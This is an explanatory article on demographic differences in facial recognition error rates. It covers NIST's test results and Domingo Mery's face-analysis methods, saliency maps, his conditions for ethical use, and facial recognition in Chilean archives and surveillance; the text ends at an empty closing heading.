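# Domingo Mery on Demographic Bias and Fairness in Facial Recognition

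## Who Domingo Mery is and how unequal error rates are measured

Domingo Mery is a computer vision researcher and Full Professor in the Department of Computer Science at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, in Santiago. He studied electrical engineering in Karlsruhe and received his doctorate in 2000 in Berlin, where he also worked with YXLON X-Ray International. X-ray testing (finding faults inside objects such as aluminium castings without cutting them open) is still first on his list of research areas, which also includes biometrics (recognising people by physical traits such as the face) and historical archives. He was a visiting professor at the University of Notre Dame's computer vision laboratory in 2014–2015, and he is an associate editor of two journals that cover biometrics, *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* and *IEEE Transactions on Biometrics,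 Behavior, and Identity Science*.

Both journals publish research on demographic fairness, according to *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Kotwal and Marcel, 2025). Face recognition systems make more mistakes on some groups than on others. A demographic differential is a difference in an error rate between groups defined by sex, skin tone, ethnicity, age or country of birth. Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are the main reference in the field. NIST prefers the term "demographic differential" to "bias", which has different meanings in statistics, sociology and engineering, according to its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*.

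### From a photograph to a decision

Verification checks whether two face images show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification searches a collection of known faces, called the gallery, for the person in a given image. For both tasks, software usually finds and aligns the face in each photograph, and a neural network turns it into a face descriptor, a list of numbers that represents that face. The system then compares two descriptors to get a similarity score. If the score reaches the threshold set by the operator, the system treats the two faces as the same person. The network was usually trained only on photographs of other people, from which it learned to extract features that distinguish one person from another.

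Gender classification software, by contrast, estimates a person's sex or gender from a single image, using categories set by its developers. It does not compare faces or identify anyone.

A face recognition system's false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts as the same person. Its false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of one person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold for a match lowers the first rate but raises the second, so anyone who builds a face matcher, including Mery, has to balance the two errors when choosing a threshold. The right choice depends on who is being scanned. A stadium watchlist system may scan tens of thousands of people a day, almost none of them on the list, so false matches are the main danger to the public. At an aircraft gate, nearly everybody is on the passenger list, so the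 usual error is turning away a genuine traveller.

### Why one threshold gives unequal results

Suppose a network gives pairs of strangers from group B slightly higher scores, on average, than pairs of strangers from group A. The threshold is far out in the tail of both sets of scores, where a small shift has a large effect on the false match rate. If the scores followed a bell curve, shifting the curve up by about 0.63 of a standard deviation would raise that rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

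A higher threshold for group B would cancel the difference, but a working system usually can't adjust its threshold for each person. To do so, it would need a demographic label for everyone it photographs. Kotwal and Marcel note that privacy or anti-discrimination law may forbid collecting such labels, and that software that guesses them adds its own errors. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, object that most academic studies overlook the fixed threshold. These studies hold the false match rate constant and report only the false non-match rate, which hides the differences in false matches that an operator would encounter in practice.

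The two rates above are invented, but they show what happens in a search. Take a gallery of 3,000 photographs, all of other people from the same group as the person in the search image. For group A, 3,000 comparisons at 1 in 10,000 give 0.3 expected false matches. For group B, at 1 in 1,000, they give 3. The chance of at least one false match is

P = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

where FMR is the false match rate and N is the number of photographs. This comes to 1 − 0.9999^3000, or about 26%, for group A, and 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%, for group B. Most searches for someone from group A correctly come back empty. Almost every search for someone from group B returns a stranger.

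In his talk *Face Recognition*, the NIST researcher Patrick Grother (2026) applies the same formula to a casino. With 500 known cheats in the gallery, a false match rate of one in a million and 10,000 daily visitors, the casino should expect five wrong matches a day.

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, meaning that a false match with one photograph doesn't change the chance of a false match with the next. A gallery with several pictures of one person, or of siblings, breaks that assumption. The expected counts of 0.3 and 3 would still be correct, but the 26% and 95% would not. Some search algorithms rescale each score based on the whole gallery, or use an index instead of making all N comparisons. NIST warns that the formula is wrong for these algorithms and that their searches have to be tested directly.

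The composition of the gallery also affects error rates. NIST gives a hypothetical gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which two different women falsely match at a rate of 1 in 100,000, two different men at 1 in 10 million, and women and men never match each other. About 20% of searches for a woman who is not in the gallery then produce a false match, against 0.8% for a man, even though the gallery contains fewer women.

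Police investigations often use no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for every search, so a search for someone who is not in the database returns 50 wrong faces whatever the person's demographic group. Differences between groups in the algorithm's false match rate then have no effect, and the result depends on the human who reviews the list.

### *Gender Shades* measured something else

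The best-known numbers in this debate come from gender classification, not face recognition. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial gender classifiers on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They graded each person's skin on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale and compared the three lighter types with the three darker ones, separately for men and women. The highest error rate of any classifier was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

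The gap is very large, and the study's design revealed it. An average over all women, or over all darker-skinned people, would have hidden much of it. The scale is less precise than the percentages make it seem. Kotwal and Marcel note that it comes from dermatology, where it describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and was not meant for computer vision.

But these are errors in guessing sex from one image. *Gender Shades* did not test verification or identification, so 34.7% is not a false match rate and cannot be converted into one. A classifier's mistaking a woman for a man does not show whether a matcher can tell her apart from every other woman in a gallery. Grother and colleagues complain that people have nonetheless widely cited such results against face recognition, and they ran their own study to measure the analogous effects in face recognition.

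### NIST's study of 2019

They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: police mugshots, photographs of applicants for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers at border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the rest, they used country of birth as a stand-in for race and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. They tested the algorithms as submitted, at fixed thresholds.

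False match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, whereas false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With most algorithms and in most of the datasets, women had false match rates 2 to 5 times those of men. In the good-quality application photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, raised for Central Americans, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In the US mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Some algorithms from Chinese developers were exceptions, with low false match rates on East Asian faces.

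False non-matches followed a less consistent pattern. In the mugshots, Asian and American Indian people had higher rates and Black people had the lowest, although the researchers suspected that differences in the time between photographs might explain this. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. Women often did too, but there were so many exceptions that the researchers would not generalize.

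In the mugshots, Black people had more false matches than white people but fewer false non-matches, so "less accurate" is too imprecise a description of how the algorithms performed on Black faces. This pattern would be expected if Black people's scores were higher throughout, making a single threshold too low for them. Which error matters more depends on the use. A phone's owner who is wrongly rejected can try again, but a false positive in a search "puts an incorrect match on a list of candidates", as Grother said when NIST announced the results.

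Most of the demographic differences found in verification also appeared in identification. However, several developers, including Idemia and NEC, submitted search algorithms whose false positive differences were too small to detect. Large gaps were therefore common in 2019 but not inherent to the technology.

### Results since 2019

NIST has continued the tests in a successor programme, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), and the 2019 figures no longer describe current products. In its December 2025 summary, NIST reports that leading algorithms are very accurate and handle poor images better, and that some developers have dealt with the demographic differences in error rates. It also reports that false positives are still generally more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young.

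The current identification test searches a gallery of about 728,000 border photographs of some 350,000 people, using about 858,000 better-quality application photographs. It covers men and women from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery return a match. At that setting, one algorithm returned a wrong person for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. Another algorithm's rate for every group was at most three times its rate for Eastern European women.

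Part of the 200 arises because the gallery holds over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which creates more chances of a false match. NIST therefore also divides each group's rate by the group's size in the gallery. On this measure, West African women had about 4 times the rate of Eastern European women with one algorithm and about 60 times with another. Differences between products are now as informative as differences between groups, so a buyer learns little from an industry average.

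For verification, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, whose tables date from March 2025, compares the worst and best false match rates across 50 combinations of region, age group and sex. In a June 2026 talk, Grother gave the example of a March 2023 algorithm set to a threshold meant to produce about 1 false match in 33,000 comparisons. The actual rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, which is more than 200 times as high. This is one older algorithm, and the best current ones may do much better. The example shows that the effects of age, sex and birthplace can compound, and that a nominal rate may be a poor guide to the rate for a particular person.

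### Proposed causes

Grother and colleagues measured the differences in 2019 without trying to explain them. NIST now attributes false non-matches largely to photography, as when a camera underexposes dark skin, overexposes fair skin, or sits at the wrong height for someone very tall or very short. False matches are harder to attribute to photography because they also occur in pristine images. For these, NIST points to training data in which some groups are scarce, and to developers who never trained their algorithms to equalise the rates across groups.

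The low false match rates of some Chinese algorithms on East Asian faces fit that account, but the evidence is indirect because NIST had not seen the training data and used the developer's location as a proxy. In the studies that Kotwal and Marcel review, however, Albiero and colleagues found that training on equal numbers of men and women did not close the accuracy gap between them, and Gwilliam and colleagues reduced racial differences more with a training set skewed towards African faces than with a balanced one. Kotwal and Marcel conclude that unbalanced data contribute to the problem but are not its only cause, and that balancing the data does not fully solve it. This is compatible with NIST's view, because having too few faces from a group in the training data can raise that group's error rate even if equal numbers are not enough to remove the gap.

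Image quality is a better-supported explanation, especially for false non-matches. Krishnapriya and colleagues narrowed the gap between African-American and Caucasian faces by improving the images, mainly because fewer genuine pairs then received very low scores. Researchers at the Maryland Test Facility, which the US Department of Homeland Security supports, found that skin reflectance predicted performance better than race did, and that the effect varied considerably between systems. Kotwal and Marcel see no consensus that skin tone itself is the main cause. Most studies judge skin tone from the photograph, so a badly lit face can be mistaken for a darker one.

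Differences in error rates may also come from traits that are not demographic but vary between groups, such as hairstyle, facial hair and makeup. Long hair or a beard covers part of the face, and if it is more common in one group, it can produce what looks like a demographic differential. Bhatta and colleagues found that balancing hairstyles reduced the gap between men and women, and Kurz and colleagues found that the gap vanished when the men and women shared the same attributes. However, Pangelinan and colleagues still found higher false match rates for women after controlling for other factors. It is still unclear how much of the gap comes from hair and makeup and how much from the faces themselves.

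## Mery's face-matching methods and his conditions for using them

At a computer vision workshop in 2019, Mery presented a face-analysis system built entirely from free software, including pre-trained neural networks. He wanted to show how easy these tools had made it for anyone with some programming skill to download pictures from social media and find out who was in them, roughly how old they were and whom they spent time with. He concluded that the technology needed rules, and he proposed five.

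### How the system works

The software first removes duplicate pictures, which made up a quarter to a third of some collections. A neural network called MTCNN then finds each face and draws a box around it. Mery recommends discarding faces that are too blurred or smaller than 25 by 25 pixels. Detection and filtering could affect groups differently, and a false non-match rate computed only from similarity scores excludes the missed and discarded faces because they never receive a score. If poor exposure makes the detector miss more dark-skinned faces, a tester has to count those losses separately.

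Other ready-made software estimates the age, gender and expression of each remaining face and works out which way it is turned. For recognition, Mery tried several networks and preferred ArcFace, which turns a face into a descriptor of 512 numbers. He scales every descriptor to length 1, so that a dot product is enough to compare two of them: multiply the first number in one by the first number in the other, do the same for the remaining 511, and add up the results. The sum is the cosine of the angle between the descriptors. It is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For descriptors x and y, the system declares a match when

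x · y > 0.4

which means an angle of less than about 66 degrees. Mery and Valdes (2019), in *Graph Representation for Face Analysis in Image Collections*, used the same detector, network and threshold in software that draws a graph of who is close to whom in a set of pictures.

Mery used a threshold of 0.4 in his experiments and does not tie it to a false match rate. That rate depends on how often strangers score above 0.4, and it has to be measured for each group because strangers' scores can run higher in one group than in another. If strangers' descriptors pointed in random directions in 512 dimensions, their dot products would have a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. A score of 0.4 would then be about nine standard deviations above the average, and false matches would almost never happen, but the descriptors of real faces are not randomly distributed.

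To sort a collection without knowing who is in it, the system clusters the faces. Each face starts as its own cluster. The system merges the two clusters that contain the most similar pair of faces, and repeats this until no remaining pair is similar enough. Because one pair is enough to merge two clusters, a single false match between a photograph of Ana and one of Berta puts all of their pictures together. With 30 pictures of each woman, 900 pairs could cause this error. One of Mery's search methods returns the whole cluster around the best match, so a search for Ana would then also return Berta. These errors would be more common in a demographic group with a higher false match rate.

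The software estimates gender as a number between 0 and 1. It records a woman if the number is above 0.5 and a man otherwise, with no category for uncertain cases. This estimate can change what a search returns. In one of Mery's examples, the software looks for the woman who appears most often alongside a given young man. If it made the kind of error that *Gender Shades* measured and labelled her a man, she would drop out of the results even if ArcFace had recognised her in every picture.

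### What the experiments show

Mery tried the system on six collections containing about 17,500 faces: tweets about the Beatles and about Donald Trump, family albums, a volleyball tournament, film clips and classroom photographs. Given one picture of a volleyball player, it returned 170 images. He published twelve of them, and readers can check that they show the right person by the number 15 on her shirt. She is often partly hidden or at a difficult angle, so the example shows that the software can match faces in difficult pictures, though not how many pictures of her it missed.

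In the classroom test, Mery used about six photographs from each of 25 sessions of a class of around 70 students. He reports results for three students, whom the system found in 100%, 96% and 68% of the sessions, and he treats the sessions where it did not find them as absences. He reports no comparison with a register taken by hand, so the system could have failed to recognise a student who was there.

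The system can also make the opposite error and mark an absent student present. The photographs contain 5,805 faces, or about 232 per session, and a false match with any one of them is enough. With a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, this would happen in about 2% of absences, and with a rate of 1 in 1,000, in about 21%. These figures are somewhat too high, because several photographs of the same classmate are not independent chances of an error. A tenfold difference between groups, which is within the range that NIST found in 2019, could therefore make the same attendance system dependable for one class and poor for another.

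The number of comparisons grows quickly with video. Mery and Valdes extracted 27,647 faces from compilations of the sitcom *Friends* and compared each with 24 enrolled actors, for a total of about 660,000 comparisons, nearly all between different people. A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce around 65 false matches, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 around 650.

Mery and Valdes do not report the actual number. Their one error figure, which ranges from 0.07 to 0.23 across four collections, measures how well the distances in the drawing reflect the connections the software had calculated. For one collection, from a wedding they had attended, they knew exactly who was present and how the guests were related. They used this knowledge to check the graph and were impressed by how close together it placed many couples and relatives. They could also have used it to count recognition errors among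 the 2,280 faces, although one wedding would provide little evidence about differences between demographic groups.

Mery's 2019 experiments also lack a false match rate or a false non-match rate, either overall or for any group. They are convincing demonstrations of what the software could do, but they provide no evidence about whether it works equally well for everyone.

### Five conditions for use

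Mery ruled out one kind of question from the start. Among the things that someone might ask of such a database, he listed whether a man's face reveals that he is a criminal or LGBTQ, and he told readers who wanted an answer that they had come to the wrong place. For the uses that remain, he proposed that face analysis must:

- respect human and civil rights such as privacy and non-discrimination;
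- not decide on its own in cases that call for human judgement;
- be trustworthy in its development and implementation;
- undergo rigorous evaluation before operational use, including of its recognition rates and false matching rates;
- be lawful, with regulation of how operators capture, process, analyse and store images, and with the acceptance of the people shown.

The call for evaluation is the most concrete of these and names the right quantities, but it does not mention groups. Without a breakdown by group, an evaluation can miss the discrimination that Mery wants to prevent.

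Suppose that 90% of the people in a test set belong to group A, whose members falsely match each other at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and 10% to group B, where the rate is 1 in 1,000. A tester picks pairs of different people at random. In 81% of the pairs both people come from A, in 1% both come from B, and in 18% there is one from each. If, for simplicity, mixed pairs never match, the overall false match rate is

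0.81 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.18 × 0 = 0.000091

or about 1 in 11,000. This is lower than the rate in either group, and eleven times lower than the rate in group B. The tester could report it truthfully, and a buyer would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Breaking the results down by group takes a lot of data. A tester who sees no false matches in n independent comparisons can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a group's rate is under 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 comparisons between different members of that group. About 250 people with one photograph each would supply that many pairs, but the tester would want more people because pairs that share a person are not independent. Each additional group needs as many comparisons, including combinations such as older women from one region. Mery's class of 70 students gives about 2,400 pairs, so even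 if the tester found no false matches, they could only conclude that the rate for the class as a whole is below about 1 in 800.

The tester also has to know which group each person belongs to. Legal limits on collecting these group labels should matter less for a test than for a system in daily use, because only the volunteers need to supply a label, and they can consent. Mery's conditions on privacy and on evaluation are therefore compatible.

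However, he does not define non-discrimination. It could mean equal false match rates or equal false non-match rates, and both will rarely hold at a single threshold. A regulator who adopted his list would have to choose between them for each use.

Human judgement is only a partial safeguard. A reviewer can reject false matches. But with a fixed threshold, galleries of the same size and the rates above, the reviewer would see about ten times as many false matches for group B as for group A. Mery does not specify which cases need human review or what the reviewer should know about the system's error rates.

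His own experiments do not clearly meet the requirement that people accept the analysis of their images. The photographer released the volleyball photographs under a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse but does not establish that the teenage players consented. Mery and Valdes took more care with the wedding photographs, which they kept private. They drew computer-generated faces in the graph and published only the guests' attributes and descriptors. But anyone with ArcFace and another photograph of a guest could probably find that guest in the published data by comparing descriptors with a dot product.

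### Mapping which parts of a face matter

A saliency map is an image that marks which parts of a face most affected a system's decision. Mery and Bernardita Morris developed a way to draw such maps for face verification, and Mery's *True Black-Box Explanation in Facial Analysis* (2022) extended it to other tasks under the name MinPlus. The method needs only the score that the software produces for an image, not access to the inside of the network, so Mery believes it could help to evaluate commercial products. In his verification experiments, the score is the same dot product of ArcFace descriptors that his 2019 system compares with 0.4.

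Suppose that two photographs of a woman have a score of 0.55. MinPlus blacks out a small, soft-edged circle in one of them, runs the comparison again and records the drop:

H(i, j) = f(X) − f(X′)

Here X is the original image, X′ is the image with a circle removed at position (i, j), and f is the score. If the score falls from 0.55 to 0.41 with the left eye covered and to 0.53 with part of a cheek covered, the eye gets a value of 0.14 and the cheek 0.02. The circle moves across the face in a grid until every grid position has a value.

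Removing parts one at a time can understate their importance. Covering one eye may lower the score only slightly if the other eye supplies much the same information. MinPlus therefore also removes parts cumulatively. It covers the spot that lowers the score most, leaves it covered, finds the spot that lowers the score most next, and repeats this until the drops become very small or it reaches a set number of rounds.

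It then works in reverse, starting from a black image, uncovering one circle at a time and recording the score that each produces by itself. It also rebuilds the face cumulatively, adding the most helpful circle in each round. This gives four maps, which MinPlus averages, smooths and rescales to run from 0 to 1. Mery and Morris's earlier method rescaled each map before averaging, which stretched a map of tiny changes to the same range as a map of large ones.

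Mery tested MinPlus on face verification, expression recognition, face detection and detection of people wearing masks. He compared it mainly with LIME and RISE, two general methods that cover random parts of an image. For the first three tasks he judged the maps by eye, and found that MinPlus produced more stable maps that focused more on the face. MinPlus involves no chance, so it gives the same map every time, whereas five runs of LIME and RISE on the same angry face, with 500 random masks per run, gave very different maps. MinPlus took four and a half minutes per image. A single run of the other methods took about three minutes, but enough runs to average out the randomness took more than 30.

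For the mask detector, Mery also scored how well the bright area of each map matched the box that the detector had drawn around the face, with 1 as the highest possible score. Over twenty images, MinPlus averaged 0.90, a version of RISE that he had modified to use soft-edged masks averaged 0.86, the original RISE 0.83, and a version of LIME 0.67. MinPlus came first or tied for first on 15 of the twenty. These results are weak evidence that MinPlus finds the features the detector relied on, because a map that highlighted the whole box evenly would get full marks without showing which features mattered.

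### Saliency maps and unequal errors

The MinPlus tests do not compare demographic groups. Gender and age come up only as attributes whose recognition the method could explain. Still, an auditor who had already found too many false matches among, say, older women could use it to draw maps for those pairs and for pairs that the software had correctly told apart. If the false matches depended mostly on glasses or the hairline, and the correct rejections on the eyes and nose, that would suggest a cause and a remedy. The maps might also help determine how much of the gap between men and women comes from hair and makeup. For a gender classifier, they could show whether short hair had led the software to label a woman as a man.

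The maps may depend on skin tone, though. MinPlus removes part of a face by turning its pixels black, which changes bright skin much more than dark or underexposed skin, so covering the same feature could lower the score less on a darker face. Mery did not test for this. Anyone comparing maps between groups would have to rule it out first, perhaps by repeating the removal with a blurred patch instead.

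An error rate cannot be calculated from any number of these maps alone, because each map covers one comparison and MinPlus draws it the same way whether the match is right or wrong. Measuring the rate requires knowing the true identities, running many comparisons and counting the mistakes. A map also does not show how close the system came to the opposite decision, because rescaling sets its brightest point to 1 whether the pair scored 0.41 or 0.90.

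### Mery's statements on demographic bias

Mery appears not to have published an audit of error rates by sex, skin tone or ethnicity. He also seems not to have discussed *Gender Shades* or NIST's demographic results in any dated public statement, although an interview in the Chilean press would be easy to miss. His work on MinPlus does cite a NIST report, but it is about how face masks affect recognition.

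He has continued to write about the ethics of AI. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Dunstan, Arriagada-Bruneau and Mery in *AI and Ethics*, appears in *Published Research*, the publication list of NuestramemorIA, a project on memory and human rights in Chile. The title suggests a discussion of benefits and harms, but it is not evidence of a position on face recognition or demographic bias. The clearest position attributable to him is still the one from 2019, that face analysis must not discriminate and that its errors must be measured before anyone relies on it.

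## Latin American faces and Mery's work on Chilean archives

NIST's 2019 study did not include Chile or any other South American country. The nearest evidence comes from people born in El Salvador, Mexico and Nicaragua, whom Grother and colleagues grouped as Central Americans. (Their text also places Honduras in the group, but their charts by country omit it.) They compared photographs of different people of the same sex and age group, at a threshold meant to produce about 1 false match in 33,000. The table gives the false match rates of one of the more accurate algorithms, from Imperial College London, for pairs of people aged 35 to 50 from the same country, with Poland included for comparison.

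| Both people born in | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Nicaragua | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 1,600 |
| El Salvador | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 870 |
| Mexico | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 910 |

Two Mexican men were about 21 times as likely to match as two Polish men. Two Salvadoran men were about 12 times as likely, and two Nicaraguan men about 7 times.

The false matches also occurred between people from different countries in the region. A Salvadoran and a Mexican man falsely matched about as often as two Salvadorans did, while a Mexican and a Pole did so only about once in 700,000 comparisons. This gives some reason to expect higher false match rates in other countries where many people have Indigenous ancestry, including Chile, but that is an extrapolation.

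An algorithm that performs well on one group may still perform badly on another. One submitted by the Chinese company Yitu falsely matched Chinese men at almost exactly the intended rate, but it falsely matched Mexican men about 11 times as often as Polish men.

In the US mugshots, at a threshold where the Imperial College algorithm gave white men 1 false match in 10,000, its false match rate was 68 times as high for American Indian women and 47 times as high for American Indian men. Grother and colleagues do not know why. They considered whether some people had been enrolled under two identities, which would make a correct match look false, but thought this unlikely because fingerprints backed up the records.

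NIST's newer summaries do not update these results. Its current identification test has no Latin American group, and its verification summary compares East Africa, East Asia and South Asia with Eastern Europe but gives no ratio for Latin America.

### Why US categories fit Chile badly

The American Indian figures can't be applied to the Mapuche, Chile's largest Indigenous people, because of how the category is defined. NIST's annex on the mugshots, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), quotes the standard that US police use for race labels. Its Indian category covers Alaskan natives, people it calls "Eskimo", and people with origins in the United States who keep a tribal or community identity. The standard would classify a Mapuche man arrested in Texas as white, because that label includes anyone of Central or South American origin "Regardless of race".

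The rule also affects the comparison group. The mugshots have no "Hispanic" label, so the white men whose false match rate serves as the baseline include an unknown number of Latin Americans. If false matches are more common among those men than among other white men, the single rate for white men doesn't show it.

Adding a Hispanic label would help in the United States, but not much in Chile. "Hispanic" describes a cultural origin, which is only weakly related to how a person's face looks. The label would put a Chilean with German grandparents, a Mapuche and a Chilean of mixed ancestry in the same group, and it would apply to nearly everyone in a Chilean test. A useful test there would need local categories, preferably ones that people choose for themselves.

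### A Brazilian test with local categories

Diano, Biesseck and colleagues did this for Brazil in *UFPR-PEs* (2026). They took 30-second clips from public videos of 5,103 elected politicians and searched for each face in a gallery of 70,861 official portraits. The politicians had declared their own race or colour in electoral records, using the Brazilian census categories: white, black, Indigenous, yellow (people of East Asian descent) and *parda*. *Parda* is the largest group, at 45.3% of the population. The researchers leave the word untranslated because it refers to appearance and social perception, whereas "mixed-race" would imply a claim about ancestry. Two Brazilians with the same ancestry may legitimately choose different categories.

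The researchers tested one network trained with ArcFace, the method behind the matcher that Mery preferred in 2019. They sorted 547,519 video frames by similarity to the politician's portrait. Frames that scored at least 0.6 were easy, those at or below 0.3 were hard, and the rest were medium. The system ranked the right person first for 99.97% of easy frames, 98.97% of medium ones and 19.10% of hard ones. It performed very well for all groups on easy and medium frames. On hard frames, it identified white politicians most often, followed by black and *parda* politicians at nearly the same rate, and did worst on yellow and Indigenous politicians.

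But the order changed when the system also had to decide whether the person was in the gallery. Indigenous politicians then had the highest accuracy, and yellow politicians still had the lowest. The two groups make up only 0.6% and 0.4% of the Brazilian population, so a few individuals with unusually good or bad videos could have a large effect on the results. The test therefore does not show that face recognition works worse for Indigenous Brazilians.

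The sorting also limits what the comparison can show. A frame counts as hard because it scored poorly against the right portrait, so low accuracy on hard frames and high accuracy on easy ones partly follow from the definition. Suppose 10% of one group's frames were hard and 2% of another's. The first group would have more errors overall even if the system did equally well on both groups' hard frames. To compare the groups fairly, an analyst needs the share of each group's frames at each level of difficulty.

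Diano and colleagues warn that other networks might show different gaps, and that electoral quotas and public funding may influence which category a politician declares. They measured how often the system finds the right person, so their results cannot be compared with NIST's ratios for false matches between strangers. Poor image quality affected their results far more than race or colour did, which is relevant to anyone working with old photographs.

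### Searching the records of the dictatorship

Mery works with poor images in NuestramemorIA, a project that uses AI to analyse and connect human rights records from the Chilean dictatorship of 1973–1990. The project's *An interdisciplinary team dedicated to preserving memory* lists him as a principal investigator and an expert in image restoration and recognising faces in low-quality pictures. The computer scientist Jocelyn Dunstan directs the project, and the team also includes historians and sociologists.

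Mery explained the method at a seminar in September 2026, according to NuestramemorIA's *Successful International Seminar on “Sites of Memory, Archives, and the Digital Humanities”* (2026). The software finds the faces in a photograph and compares them with a gallery of 3,000 photographs, looking for "reasonably high similarity scores".

The project's home page, NuestramemorIA's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Chile's Historical Memory*, reports more than 30 positive identifications through facial recognition. It does not give the number of searches or wrong candidates, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. The page also advertises 95% accuracy, but for a system that answers questions about the Letelier case, not for facial recognition.

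Even a good matcher would produce many wrong candidates. Searching for 1,000 faces takes 3 million comparisons, nearly all between different people. A false match rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about 30 false matches, as many as the identifications the project reported, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 300. The rate for these photographs is unknown. NIST measured its rates on modern portraits, and the rates for faded prints or small faces in a crowd could be quite different.

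Restoration could also introduce errors. NuestramemorIA's *Presentation in Mexico* (2025) records that Mery and his colleague Cristóbal Vásquez presented work on language models and facial reconstruction to the International Red Cross and the Universidad Iberoamericana in October 2025. Software that reconstructs a damaged face fills in missing detail from what it learned from other faces. If few of those faces were Chilean, or few were Mapuche, it might add features the person never had. Researchers who match restored faces should therefore also compare the originals and check whether restoration raises the similarity scores between different people.

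### Who is easy to find

According to NuestramemorIA, the method has worked very well for people with many images in the database, such as President Salvador Allende and the singer Víctor Jara. This is to be expected, because a new picture of Allende may show him in profile, in shadow or ten years younger than in his official portrait, and a large set of photographs is more likely to include a similar one.

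Suppose that each photograph of a person in the gallery has a probability q of scoring above the threshold against a new picture of that person. With k photographs, the chance of finding the person is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

if the photographs succeed or fail independently. With q = 0.3, one photograph gives a 30% chance and ten give 97%. The real benefit would be smaller, since ten pictures from the same rally may all fail for the same reason, but someone known only from an identity card would still be much harder to find.

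Having many photographs of Allende would make the software more likely both to find him and to mistake other people for him. If the false match rate is 1 in 1,000, an unknown man has about a 5% chance of matching at least one of 50 photographs of Allende, again assuming the comparisons are independent, but only a 0.1% chance of matching someone with a single photograph.

Historians can easily catch the second error because they know Allende's face well. But they may be unable to confirm or reject a match for a farm worker who disappeared in 1973 and left one blurred portrait. A correct match counts as a success only once someone can confirm it, so the results could look better for famous people than for everyone else.

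The inequality comes from who was photographed and whose pictures survived, so it would exist even if the network had identical error rates for every demographic group. It could coincide with a demographic differential if, for example, poor, rural or Mapuche victims had fewer photographs. That is plausible, but NuestramemorIA has not reported results by group. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing people from different groups who have the same number of gallery photographs of similar quality.

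### What human validation can do

Dunstan told the seminar that the project's methods need experts in history, the social sciences and law, and that "if they aren't validated, they're useless". NuestramemorIA does not describe how its experts confirm a facial match. This matters because the search picks the most similar faces out of 3,000 photographs, so its wrong candidates will often be lookalikes. A reviewer who compares only the two faces therefore has the hardest version of the task. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at comparing faces, that ability varies widely, and that the reviewer's sex and race can interact with those of the people in the photographs.

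Other evidence is therefore more useful than looking at the photograph again. A caption, a date, a prison register or a relative's testimony can show whether the person could have been in the picture. Historians can spend weeks gathering such evidence and can leave a doubtful match unresolved.

Garay (2019), writing for the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, describes the case of Guillermo Ibarrola, whom police detained at a Buenos Aires station after the city's facial recognition system flagged him for a robbery. Ibarrola had never been to the city where the robbery took place. He told the police that it must be a mistake, but they held him for six days.

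### Facial recognition in Chilean malls and streets

Chile's best-documented early system was at the Los Dominicos shopping centre in eastern Santiago, where the Mall Plaza chain presented facial recognition cameras in November 2018. Ragas (2020) recounts in *La batalla por los rostros* that the announced plan was to check visitors' faces against a database of the investigative police (PDI). The PDI denied this and said it was not analysing images in real time. The mall's operations manager said that only the PDI analysed the images and that the mall stored nothing.

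Garay reports that the PDI also tested the software and that 90% of the results were false positives, but he does not say what the 90% is a share of. Most likely, nine in ten alerts were wrong, since a system that flagged 90% of innocent shoppers would be useless. If so, the software may have been more accurate than the figure suggests. Suppose that 10,000 people visit, one of them is wanted, and the system recognises that person but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It would produce one correct alert and about ten false ones, making about 91% of its alerts false. Nearly all visitors would pass without being flagged, but a guard who trusted an alert would usually stop the wrong person. Garay does not break the PDI's figure down by sex, skin tone or ethnicity, so it cannot show who was wrongly flagged.

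The municipalities of Las Condes and Lo Barnechea used facial recognition with street cameras. Garay later described their system in an article for Derechos Digitales, republished by Hive Mind, that drew on a 2021 investigation by the journalists María Fernanda Leiva and Tamara Silva. The two municipalities paid US$582,880 for software from the French company Idemia and connected it to ten cameras each. After a year, the system had recognised ten possible suspects, at a cost of about US$58,000 per suspect. The mayor of Lo Barnechea said face masks worn during the pandemic had made a proper evaluation impossible.

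According to Ragas, the mayor of Las Condes, Joaquín Lavín, described an obstacle other than masks in December 2019. He wrote that the system was underused because there was no database to compare the faces with. Nine days later, during the mass protests, he announced that it had helped to identify the people who set fire to a bank in a neighbouring municipality, but he did not say what database it had used.

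It is unclear whether Las Condes bought one of the Idemia search algorithms that showed no detectable demographic differences in false positives in NIST's 2019 tests. If it did, the system may have been unusually fair across demographic groups, but Derechos Digitales would still have opposed it.

### The case against accurate surveillance

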